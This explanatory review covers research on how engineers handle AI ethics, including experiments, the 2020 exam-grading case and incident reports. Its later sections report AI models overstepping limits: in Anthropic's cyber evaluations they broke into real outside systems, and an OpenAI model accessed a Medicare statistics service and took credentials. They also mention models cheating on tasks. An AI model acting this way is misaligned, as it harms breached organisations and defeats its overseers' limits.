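Companies' practices have also become more formal. In early studies, fairness testing depended on individuals who cared about it, and some developers found a bias by accident or first discussed it in casual conversation. Studies published since 2023 describe regular testing procedures, review committees, and engineers and designers who work only on responsible AI. Some employers now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Such targets could help the engineer on the hiring tool who spends part of a quarter looking into career breaks and has no results to show for it.

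More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and the complaint appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025. Responsible AI teams are often severely understaffed and have to fit their tests into product teams' timetables. Practitioners describe burnout, and some choose other projects because those have more money and staff.

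The figure of 120 is a count of papers, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies or engineers have this problem. Most of the studies asked people about obstacles, and most people can name one. Managers in other departments would probably also say that they needed more staff. The finding is still persuasive because researchers with different questions have heard the same complaint in many kinds of company for six years.

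Lack of knowledge is just as common a theme, with more than 120 papers reporting that practitioners lack expertise or training, even when responsible AI is their job. In one study from 2023, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. If a toolkit had ten independent measures and a biased model had a 20% chance of passing each, the model would pass at least one 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an engineer who can choose a measure after seeing the results will often find one that makes the model look good.

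More than 100 papers describe tools and guidelines as too general for the job. Many fairness toolkits evaluate a model's predictions but offer little help with earlier steps, such as choosing the data. An engineer working on the hiring tool can download software to compare shortlisting rates, but not to decide whether "stayed two years" is a sensible measure of merit.

Regulation has helped less than one might hope. Deng and colleagues discuss studies of fields already covered by privacy and anti-discrimination laws, including human resources, finance and healthcare. Companies in these fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it. The same review found that companies often start expanding this work when they expect a new law, before it can be enforced. If that is right, postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules may already have weakened this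 effect.

### Where the ethics jobs went

The review's account of growing professional roles seems to conflict with figures from All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that tracks the job market for what it calls responsible technology. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Deb Donig reports that jobs focused on ethics fell from 58% of responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 8% in 2025. By then, technical jobs in compliance and regulatory requirements made up 66%. She says the field has "largely evaporated".

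These are shares of a total that may have changed a lot, and Donig doesn't give the number of jobs in each year. If, for example, the total grew from 1,000 responsible-technology jobs in 2021 to 5,000 in 2025, the number of ethics jobs would have fallen from 580 to 400, and there would be 3,300 technical jobs in 2025. The review might lead one to expect growth like this in the field as a whole. But the total would have had to grow more than sevenfold (58 ÷ 8) for the number of ethics jobs to stay the same. That number therefore probably fell, but the percentages alone can't show by how much, or whether the field shrank.

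The two sources also classify jobs differently. Donig's *The State of Responsible, Ethical, and Public Interest Tech Jobs* separates technical roles from ethical ones, which deal with philosophical or moral questions about harms and benefits, and from civic or policy roles. Deng and colleagues count all of these as professional roles in responsible AI. An engineer who runs fairness tests full time therefore adds to the growth in their review but lowers the share of ethics jobs in Donig's figures. Some of the change may also be in job titles. A company's 2021 advertisement for an "algorithmic auditor" and its 2025 advertisement for an "AI compliance engineer" could describe much the same work.

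Donig's ethics category also includes diversity specialists, whose jobs may have disappeared for reasons that have little to do with AI. Donig writes in *Introducing the Responsible Technology Workforce Series* that All Tech Is Human's research on this workforce draws on over 5,700 job postings as well as interviews. Postings reflect hiring more than employment, so a job that an ethicist took in 2021 and still holds would not be advertised in 2025.

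Both accounts could therefore be right, and they partly agree. Donig says that companies increasingly offer the remaining ethics positions as temporary contracts with little influence, and Deng and colleagues also found that design, user-facing and policy roles were fragile. Donig is more positive in *From Principles to Frameworks to Professionalization*, which describes 2025 as a year in which the field matured from ethical principles into professional practice.

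Whether this counts as progress depends on what a company needs. A compliance engineer can make sure that the hiring tool has documentation and passes its fairness test, which is an improvement on 2019, when there might not have been a test. But her job may not include asking whether the test measures the right thing. If it isn't anyone else's job either, the question will be asked only if an engineer happens to think of it.

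### Whose experience the studies record

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a few rich countries. Only nine of the 161 papers included participants from Asia, compared with 62 that included participants from Europe. The review gives inconsistent figures for the United States, about 80% of the papers in one place and 38% in another, but Americans are the largest group either way. China develops many of the world's leading AI models, so having only nine papers for all of Asia is a serious gap. There may be somewhat more research on Asia than the review found, because its search terms were in English and probably missed studies published in Chinese or Japanese.

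The imbalance also affects how researchers interpret what workers tell them. One study compared technology workers in China and the United States. The Americans worried that large datasets would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese workers hoped the technology would reduce income differences between regions. Deng and colleagues present this as a sign of low awareness in China. But wanting to help poorer regions is an ethical view, and the Chinese workers may have been thinking about a different kind of inequality. They could be too optimistic, but that wouldn't mean they hadn't thought about ethics.

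Researchers have also spoken mainly to machine-learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and people who study users, and much less to product managers, lawyers, executives and the staff who buy AI systems. So the wider literature, like the interviews about authority, seldom includes the people who set priorities. One exception is a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, which found that companies had trouble putting published guidelines into practice. Executives may be more willing to report this difficulty than to say that they chose to spend the money on something else.

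The review's search ended in August 2025, and most of the studies it found concern systems that classify or predict. It is unclear how far their findings apply to companies that train large general-purpose models, or to engineers who supervise AI agents. Deng and colleagues say researchers know too little about the leading AI laboratories in particular. These laboratories have more money than most companies, but they compete to release new models quickly, so conditions there could be better or worse than in the companies researchers have studied.

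The studies are uneven in method as well as geography. The 106 interview studies averaged 27 participants each, and the 28 surveys averaged 201. That implies about 2,900 interview participants and 5,600 survey respondents in total, although some people may have taken part in several studies. A few very large surveys raise the average, so a typical survey had fewer than 201 respondents. Two papers included controlled experiments, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and asks about what they are doing.

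## Experiments and observation at work: what changes engineers' decisions

Surveys and interviews record what engineers say they would do or remember doing. To find out what changes their decisions, researchers have to run experiments or watch engineers work. Few have done either, and the best experiments date from 2018 to 2020, but they test several popular remedies, beginning with codes of ethics.

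### A code of ethics and eleven scenarios

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the Association for Computing Machinery's newly revised code. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience to imagine joining a fictional company as a lead developer. They told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then worked through 11 scenarios, choosing between two actions or answering "unsure".

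One scenario resembled the case of an engineer who took self-driving-car code home from Waymo before joining a competitor, Uber. Participants could download data to a personal drive and continue working at home, or stay late at work. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late, both in the group that saw the code of ethics (41 of 49) and in the group that didn't (47 of 56). None of the 11 scenarios showed a statistically significant difference between those who saw the code of ethics and those who didn't, for students or professionals.

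The code could not have improved answers to the Waymo question much, because most people chose the safer option anyway. Other questions divided people more evenly. The biggest gap among professionals was on another question about intellectual property, where 71% of those with the code and 50% of those without it chose the first option. On a single question, chance would produce a gap that large about 2.5% of the time. Over 11 independent questions, the probability of at least one such gap is about 24% (1 − 0.975¹¹). The students' answers to the same question barely differed (45% and 47%), so the gap among professionals was probably due to chance.

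The study can't rule out a modest effect from the ACM code. With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more on any one question. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the study compared the code with a general appeal to ethics. People at a company that never mentions ethics might do worse than either group.

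The answers were also only intentions, given without pressure from a deadline or a manager. A code that doesn't change people's answers when the ethical choice has no downside for them seems unlikely to change their decisions when it does. But a code could still help by giving an engineer something to quote to a manager who wants her to cut corners, which a questionnaire filled in alone can't test. Experiments in other fields have had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code.

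McNamara and colleagues noticed a more promising pattern by accident. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students later mentioned the scandal, and none of them had agreed to build the cheating software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students had agreed. So had 42 of the 105 professionals, only one of whom mentioned Volkswagen. Famous cases may therefore influence developers more than principles do. But students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, and the study did not randomly assign who knew the story. Showing it to a random half of a new group would be a simple way to test its effect.

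### Better data, reminders and guidance

In another experiment, reported in *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 engineers write algorithms to predict people's maths performance from biographical details on a job application. About four-fifths were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was graded homework. They averaged 1.2 years of work experience. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers, who averaged nearly four years.

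The data came from the OECD's international survey of adult skills. Each algorithm had to assess the same 20,000 people, whose real test scores the researchers knew. In the trial's registered plan, *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe a "dataset of convenience" that was skewed against women and fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. Three of the four randomly assigned groups trained their algorithms on such data.

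| Group | Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed | None | Baseline |
| Better data | Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers put in more hours |
| Reminder | Skewed | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, but not because of less bias |
| Guidance | Skewed | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples | Less bias among those who understood the paper, but most didn't follow it and did worse than the reminder group |

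The researchers measured bias by comparing predictions with the real scores and by submitting pairs of candidates identical except for gender. The paired test alone would have missed any bias that reached the algorithm through fields other than gender.

Most of the bias came from the data. In their conference summary, Cowgill and colleagues give the direction of most of these effects but the size of only one: about a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' own behaviour. Engineers with better data worked longer and responded more to incentives, which the researchers varied at random by changing the pass mark and the extra credit. This is probably because an hour's work achieves more with good data.

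The result for reminders is easy to misread, because a prediction can become more accurate without becoming fairer. The usual measure of error has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a woman's real score is 250, and the engineers' algorithms predict 240 on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The mean squared error is 10² + 12² = 244. If a reminder makes everyone more careful, the standard deviation might fall to 6 while the average stays at 240. The error then falls by 44%, to 136, but the algorithms still underrate her by 10 points on average. A manager who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the reminder had dealt with the bias.

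The guidance result is partly encouraging for advocates of more technical training, since engineers who understood the advice did reduce bias. But they may have been better programmers to begin with. A company that hands out the same paper will also get the overall result across everyone who receives it, including those who ignore it or apply it wrongly.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. Diversity still helped, because two men's errors tended to resemble each other more than a man's and a woman's did. If two algorithms have errors of equal variance with correlation ρ, averaging their predictions leaves a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of that variance, which is 90% when ρ is 0.8 and 60% when ρ is 0.2. A mixed team can therefore make better predictions even if none of its members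 is fairer than the others. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the study provides less evidence about those groups.

These results may not carry over well to a real hiring tool. The experiment scored engineers on a representative sample, so those who reduced bias scored higher. A company usually tests its tool against its own past decisions, and an engineer who works harder on that test may just reproduce the old bias more faithfully. Representative data is also hard to get. The OECD had tested a cross-section of adults, but an employer knows how people performed only if it hired them, so it would have to hire some applicants at random to get comparable data.

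### Knowing about a problem and noticing it

In both experiments, the researchers showed people the ethical question or the skewed data and measured their response. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, studied whether engineers notice a problem in the first place. She tested datasheets, which explain how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what people shouldn't use it for.

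Boyd gave 23 people with machine-learning experience, eight of them students, about 25 minutes to plan a face-recognition system for an imaginary chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". Everyone received the same 171 photographs, of which 71% showed men and 89% showed people who looked white. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet with a description of the imbalance and a warning that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to their publication. The participants said what they were thinking as they worked, and Boyd recorded their screens.

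Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. The difference is promising but far from conclusive, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour about 15% of the time. Four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they first raised an issue. One of them asked, "So the subjects didn't give permission?" The one person who had a datasheet but didn't open it never mentioned an ethical issue, even when Boyd asked about ethics directly.

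Boyd's follow-up questions matter just as much for the rest of the research on engineers. Only 11 of the 23 participants raised an ethical issue while working, but 22 had done so by the end of the interview, including everyone without a datasheet. Half of those 22 could recognise a problem but didn't mention one until asked. Interviewers who ask engineers about ethics and then report that engineers are well aware of it may be measuring awareness that their own question prompted. However, some participants may have noticed a problem while working and thought it irrelevant to the task.

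Participants who noticed the same kind of problem didn't always agree on what it meant. One was happy to support law enforcement and found the project morally acceptable. Another imagined the police arriving, seeing a customer reach for his wallet and mistaking it for a gun. A third approved of spotting repeat offenders but had second thoughts because the list of offenders would probably come from the police and might be biased too. Their views of the police shaped their views of the software, so a document about photographs was unlikely to settle their disagreement.

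The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so participants in both groups were probably already thinking about race and policing. They only made plans, and they knew a researcher was listening. The datasheet was also unusually frank, and a company writing about its own data might leave out the sentence that made people stop.

### Training sessions in 2025 and 2026

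Newer research on ethics training mostly compares people before and after a session, or describes how the session went. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), 15 small groups discussed technology design in a role-playing exercise with AI agents. Participants showed more ethical sensitivity afterwards, measured by two sets of questions, one about noticing issues and one about reasoning about consequences. Both sets were internally consistent (0.71 and 0.81; researchers usually accept anything above 0.70), which means that people answered related questions in similar ways, not that high scorers behave differently at work. One participant said that "just having the chance to discuss ethics" made them more aware, so an ordinary conversation might have worked as well.

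*Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) reports gains in engagement and moral reasoning in three pilots of structured exercises for people who oversee AI systems. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* describes eleven training sessions, including one with 15 AI researchers, engineers and developers in Serbia in June 2026. The trainers observed where participants struggled and whether the exercises helped them turn a concern into something they could act on. Such observation is a sensible way to improve a course, but it can't establish what effects the course has.

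Boyd's method would be a better test of training. Researchers could train a random half of a group of engineers, wait a month, then give everyone a flawed dataset without mentioning ethics and count how many in each half point out the flaw. If training had as large an effect as the datasheets appeared to have, about 40 people in each half would usually be enough to detect it.

### Teams that talk freely about imaginary products

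Companies rarely let researchers listen to real discussions of ethics, which can involve trade secrets and legal risks. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, found many teams reluctant to give them access, so they instead watched co-workers play a card game called *What Could Go Wrong?*. Players combine a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a complication, such as a blind user or a swarm of locusts. The 16 participants came from three teams at two multinational companies and a group of activists. Each team played for an hour and a half, and the researchers then interviewed all but one of the players individually about how the game compared with discussions at work.

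During the game, colleagues told each other things they hadn't shared before. When someone played the card "Random Crashes", one man said he had once worked on a robot that killed its operator. His team worked on physical systems and often discussed safety, but he had never mentioned the death to them. An interviewer who didn't know about it would have had no reason to ask. Because he told the story during the game, the researchers could then ask his colleagues how it had affected them.

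At work, by contrast, people dropped concerns without anyone arguing that the concerns were wrong. Colleagues treated them as "out of scope", meaning that the team couldn't or wouldn't act on them. One participant said they had raised the climate impact of large language models and got nowhere, because the team had instructions to use them. Others said that engineers dismissed a problem as an edge case, or that discussions moved quickly to whatever a technical change could fix. On the hiring tool, someone might ask whether an employer should be predicting how long applicants will stay, and colleagues could end the discussion by calling the question out of scope, without having to defend the prediction.

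Participants' willingness to speak also depended on who was present. One felt free to talk about workplace surveillance during the game but wouldn't have done so in front of managers. Another woman, who wasn't an engineer, said she doubted her own objection when an engineer with 20 years at the company disagreed. But a team that played with its manager reported no such difficulty. One member said they were all peers, given their past experience in a formal ethics team, and she knew she could share freely. A team's norms may therefore partly offset differences in power.

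Players could speak freely only because the products were imaginary. One participant had seen the same thing in ethics training, where people discussed hypothetical cases openly but became defensive as soon as the trainer turned to their own projects. Widder and colleagues conclude that games are unlikely to change products directly, but think they may help people find colleagues who share their concerns. One player said she had learned "who my allies are in this fight", though it is unknown whether those allies later did anything together.

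The researchers observed the game, but most of what they report about ordinary work comes from the interviews. The study is therefore better evidence of what people say in a safer setting than of what happens in a product meeting. Also, only two of the 12 company employees had "engineer" in their job titles, and most of the others were research scientists.

### How a business problem becomes a prediction problem

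Ethnographers get closer to ordinary work by spending long enough with a team to see choices that nobody thinks of as decisions. Deng and colleagues cite Passi and Barocas, who studied how data scientists formulate a problem, or turn a business aim into something a computer can predict. They observed that teams often neglected fairness at this stage. In the hiring tool, this is when the team defines a "good candidate" as someone who stayed two years. An engineer who is later asked about fairness will probably talk about how she tested the model, because by then the two-year measure is just part of the task.

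A field study by Passi and Jackson found that teams kept poor records of how they had prepared their data and chosen their measures of success. These gaps later made test results ambiguous and the models' outputs hard to explain. An interviewer at that point can learn that the team struggles with explainability, but may not discover that an earlier, unrecorded choice caused the problem.

According to Deng and colleagues, more recent studies show teams considering bias earlier, even while they formulate the problem. That would be progress, but one of the studies they cite is Olson's survey, which asked practitioners about their work without observing it. Practitioners may say they think about fairness at the start because they now know they should, whether or not they do. Another ethnography of the same kind would be the best way to check.

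### The remedies that engineers ask for

The engineers at the 2020 Nordic workshop wanted training, better documentation, clearer standards, room for discussion and protection for people who speak up. The experiments provide some support for documentation, if it is as candid as Boyd's datasheet. Technical training seems to help those who absorb it. The evidence for relying on a code of ethics is poor, at least when engineers only read the code. Discussion can make people more candid, but the card game gives little reason to expect a company to change its product as a result. Of the interventions, better data most clearly reduced bias, and getting it depends as much on budgets as on ethics.

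None of these studies tested a no-blame rule, legal protection for whistleblowers, an independent adviser or an engineer's right to delay a launch. The evidence for checklists is only slightly stronger. Widder and colleagues cite earlier work by Madaio and colleagues, who designed a fairness checklist with practitioners and found that it might help individuals raise concerns without looking like troublemakers. That finding is a good reason to try a checklist, but it doesn't show what happens when a team uses one.

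Most of the untested remedies would give engineers more power, which many of them say they lack. These remedies are also harder to test. A researcher can give a datasheet to one engineer and not to another, but a no-blame rule has to cover a whole team. A large company could still test such a rule, for example by introducing it in 20 of 40 teams of eight. Teammates tend to behave alike, so each extra person on a team adds less information. If the correlation within teams is 0.1, the 320 engineers would provide about as much information as 188 unrelated people (320 ÷ [1 + 7 × 0.1]).

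Choosing what to count is harder, because people will report more problems if the rule works, but also if their products are getting worse. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by giving every team the same flawed dataset, then counting how many report the flaw and how many correct it before release. The company would have to agree to the test and let the researchers publish the results even if they were embarrassing.

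## Incident reports: ethical problems that builders found only after release

In a real project, unlike a study where researchers plant a flaw in a dataset, nobody knows in advance what engineers need to find, and a flaw may go unnoticed until it has affected people. The builders or an official body then sometimes publish an account of what went wrong. These accounts can help distinguish between harms that nobody could have known about, harms the builders knew about and accepted, and harms nobody looked for.

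### The 2020 exam grades

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. Ministers wanted students to get calculated grades instead, with a distribution similar to other years', and this was in effect the specification for the grading system. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, built the system and explained its choices in the interim report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

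For each subject, teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked the students. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests people are better at comparing students than at estimating their grades. The teachers' grades were generous. Using them unchanged would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. That is fair for one student, but it makes the overall results too high because some students have a bad day every year.

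The model therefore used each school's results from earlier years to predict how many of each grade its students would get in a subject. It adjusted the prediction if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If the prediction for a school's 20 maths students included two As and no A*, the top-ranked student would get an A, even if her teacher was right to expect an A*. One exceptional student in an average year group would hardly change the prediction.

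Ofqual's grading model treated small classes differently because their past results are a poor guide to future ones. If each student at a school has a 20% chance of an A, the share who get one will typically vary by about 4 percentage points in a group of 100, but by 16 points in a group of six. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both current and past entries, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades. Those grades were too high on average, so students in small classes kept some of the inflation that the model removed from larger classes. Ofqual knew this and reported that it made results in some subjects much higher. Small classes are more common in fee-paying schools, so the precaution, though statistically sensible, tended to favour students who already had advantages.

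The regulator, Ofqual, had tested the model fairly thoroughly. In April and May it worked with outside experts to compare several models on earlier years' data. It chose the one that predicted grades most accurately without systematically affecting groups that equality law protects. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but in only 12 of 22 subjects at GCSE, the exams students take at 16. Ofqual considered this accuracy broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking.

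But the test was easier than the real task. The A-level figures left out schools with fewer than ten entries in a subject. Teachers hadn't submitted rankings in 2019, so the test presumably couldn't include their ranking mistakes. And "within one grade" is a lenient standard for a student whose university place depends on exact grades. If each grade has a 60% chance of being exactly right, and the chances are independent, a student taking three A levels has a 22% chance of receiving three correct grades (0.6³).

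Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias between demographic or socio-economic groups. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, nevertheless describe the algorithm as "highly discriminatory". They may disagree partly because they are comparing different things. Suppose two schools each enter 20 students, and the model gives two As to the first school and eight to the second, when the students would have earned four and six in real exams. The total is correct, but two students at the first school lose an A because of how earlier students did. If errors like this go in both directions across thousands of schools, the averages for large groups can look normal even though the grades are unfair to many individuals.

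A-level results came out on 13 August. Ofqual correctly reported that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's grade or identical to it, but the model had also lowered about 39% of teachers' grades, nearly all by one grade. Students protested, and Ofqual abandoned the method four days after the results came out. Roger Taylor, its chair, acknowledged that the approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence, and that appeals had burdened teachers. He didn't blame a fault in the calculation; the model had done roughly what the government asked for, but the public would not accept the grades it produced.

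Most of the harm was therefore known and accepted. In the report it published with the results, Ofqual wrote that some students might think they would have done better in an exam, and added, "We will never know." It offered them exams in the autumn. Ofqual and ministers seem to have misjudged whether students would accept a grade that depended on their school's past results.

The replacement also had problems, and people still disagreed about what was fair. Each student's final grade was the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). At least about 14% of grades were therefore A*, the outcome Ofqual had called implausible. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, a later study of the teachers' grades, found that students in the most deprived areas gained relative to other students, but also that grades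 rose slightly more at independent schools than at other types of school.

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Morley and colleagues object that this phrase implies that a system is good or bad in itself and draws attention away from design decisions. They are right in this case, because people chose to hold the national distribution steady and set the threshold at 15 students, and the algorithm applied those choices.

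### Anthropic's tests and the open internet

The two cases from 2026 happened before release, so monitoring after launch would have come too late. The companies were still testing or training the models, but the tests were connected to the real internet.

Anthropic measures how well its models can attack computers so that it can design suitable safeguards before release. In its "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to find secret information on a fictional company's network. The models run without some of their usual safeguards to show what they can do. An outside partner called Irregular built the exercises that went wrong. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open.

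Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, the models reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model's actions affected 15 outside systems. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, in which the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

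In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its makers intend. The models had repeatedly described the internet as simulated in their written reasoning, and Anthropic took this to be what they believed. In September, Anthropic (2026) concluded instead that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued the task. It also said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what a model said it believed.

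Engineers tested this by rerunning parts of the worst incident with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, so the configuration was not the only cause. But Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off as intended. Engineers already knew how to check a connection, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a model reliably cautious.

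Testing the connection before an exercise started would also have been more effective than reading records afterwards, because it would have protected every run that used the same setup. The July account covers six harmful runs out of 141,006, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of such records. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.99⁶), and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

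In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year. The effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to make sure the exercise can be solved, and to monitor the model as it works.

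Under another new rule, partners should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if someone has left the connection open, whereas a model that discovers the old wording is false has to work out what else in its instructions is false. The new instruction is easy to write, though the September findings suggest that a model might not always obey it.

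Someone could easily have discovered this part of the harm by checking whether the connection was really closed, but nobody did. The models' behaviour is harder to classify. Anthropic had seen milder versions of it in earlier tests but did not know how far a model would take it. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its intended limits.

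### The Medicare statistics service

In June 2026, during training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model wasn't meant for public release and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's products. It was supposed to answer such questions from published statistics, according to the company's statement, quoted in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

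When the model had trouble finding the figure, it gained unauthorised access to a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Models also accessed the websites of three other public bodies in less serious ways. The material they downloaded from one of these, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, seems to have been public already.

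OpenAI discovered all this while reviewing old records, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. It then took several weeks to tell the Australians. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament, and Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026) gives the date each agency was told.

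| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When the company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July (it reached two of the three organisations) |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | August | By September |
| OpenAI, Medicare statistics | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| OpenAI, Victorian health department | June | Mid-August | 10 September |
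| OpenAI, New South Wales crime statistics | June | Mid-August | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Institute of Health and Welfare | June | Mid-August | 24 September |

Services Australia heard about the breach 83 days after it happened, and OpenAI's security team had a record of it for at least 29 of those days. OpenAI sent its message to an address for public tip-offs, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials didn't learn of the breach until nine days after the message arrived, so some of the delay was on the government's side.

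OpenAI also said in the first message that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Its public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), promised to set out what the company knew and listed credentials among what the model had retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but an agency that relied on the first message would have had less reason to change its passwords.

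Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Any engineer who has found a fault but not yet its cause faces the same choice. She can report it now and perhaps be wrong, or wait until she is sure and leave other people exposed.

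The two companies' experience supports reporting early. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after finding the incidents, and later had to correct its explanation of why the models had acted as they did. The correction was embarrassing, but the organisations could start repairs in July. OpenAI waited at least four weeks, and its later statement still contradicted the message it had sent, so the delay did not make the message accurate.

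At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said that the company would have told the government within days. That is consistent with how quickly it has disclosed incidents after finding them, though it took about seven months to find the one from January. Slow disclosure also long predates AI agents. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of 165 cases, the agency reported the breach 50 days or more after learning of it.

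The break-in and the delay need to be judged separately. An engineer in June might reasonably have thought that a question about skin medicines was harmless, and OpenAI calls the breach a new kind of cyber incident. But AI companies already knew that models sometimes cheat to complete a task, and Anthropic had been building tools to detect this since early 2025. Even if nobody could have predicted which website the model would reach, someone could have examined the risk of giving a model with reduced safeguards a hard question and a live internet connection. The delay after 12 August was not due to unforeseeable effects, because by then the company knew what had happened.

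### Decisions outside the model

In most of the interviews, engineers talked about data, accuracy, fairness and explanations, and nobody in those studies described a network setting or an e-mail address as an ethical matter. Yet in 2026, the harm depended heavily on which connections were open, which safeguards were off, who checked a partner's work and when the company told the people affected. In the exam case, a target set by ministers mattered more than the quality of the prediction.

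This is partly encouraging, because engineers are good at this kind of work. The Finnish developers of 2019 had no method for dealing with social effects but felt responsible for bugs, and an internet connection that should have been closed is much like a bug. An engineer can test the connection without first settling what fairness means, but she needs to know that the test is her job. Neither of the two companies involved in Anthropic's exercises knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review in July.

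Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. By spring 2026, its staff were producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them. The company stopped all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. This account supports the engineers who say they lack time, and an employer has less reason than they do to make that excuse.

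Engineers lacked the authority to make other decisions. Morley and colleagues surveyed 54 AI practitioners, and only 13% thought that a company's executives should hold some of the responsibility for ethical design, while 24% thought that everyone involved should. The survey spread through social media and mailing lists, so these views may not be typical. Still, the figure for executives looks too low given the incidents, because a junior engineer can report that a model has entered a government system but usually can't decide to telephone the government. Fewer than two-thirds of respondents were confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, or that anyone would listen.

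### Which failures leave a report, and who writes it

The exam grades became a scandal within days because a whole year group received them at once and could compare them with the grades their teachers had expected. Rejected job applicants cannot make that kind of comparison, so a hiring tool could do as much harm over several years without anyone writing a report about it.

The 2026 incidents are on record because the companies had kept detailed logs and searched them. Anthropic started its search only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. That was too many for people to read, so the company used Claude to review them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A developer that keeps poor logs or never searches them will have fewer published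 incidents than one that searches carefully, so the number of published incidents is a bad measure of a company's safety.

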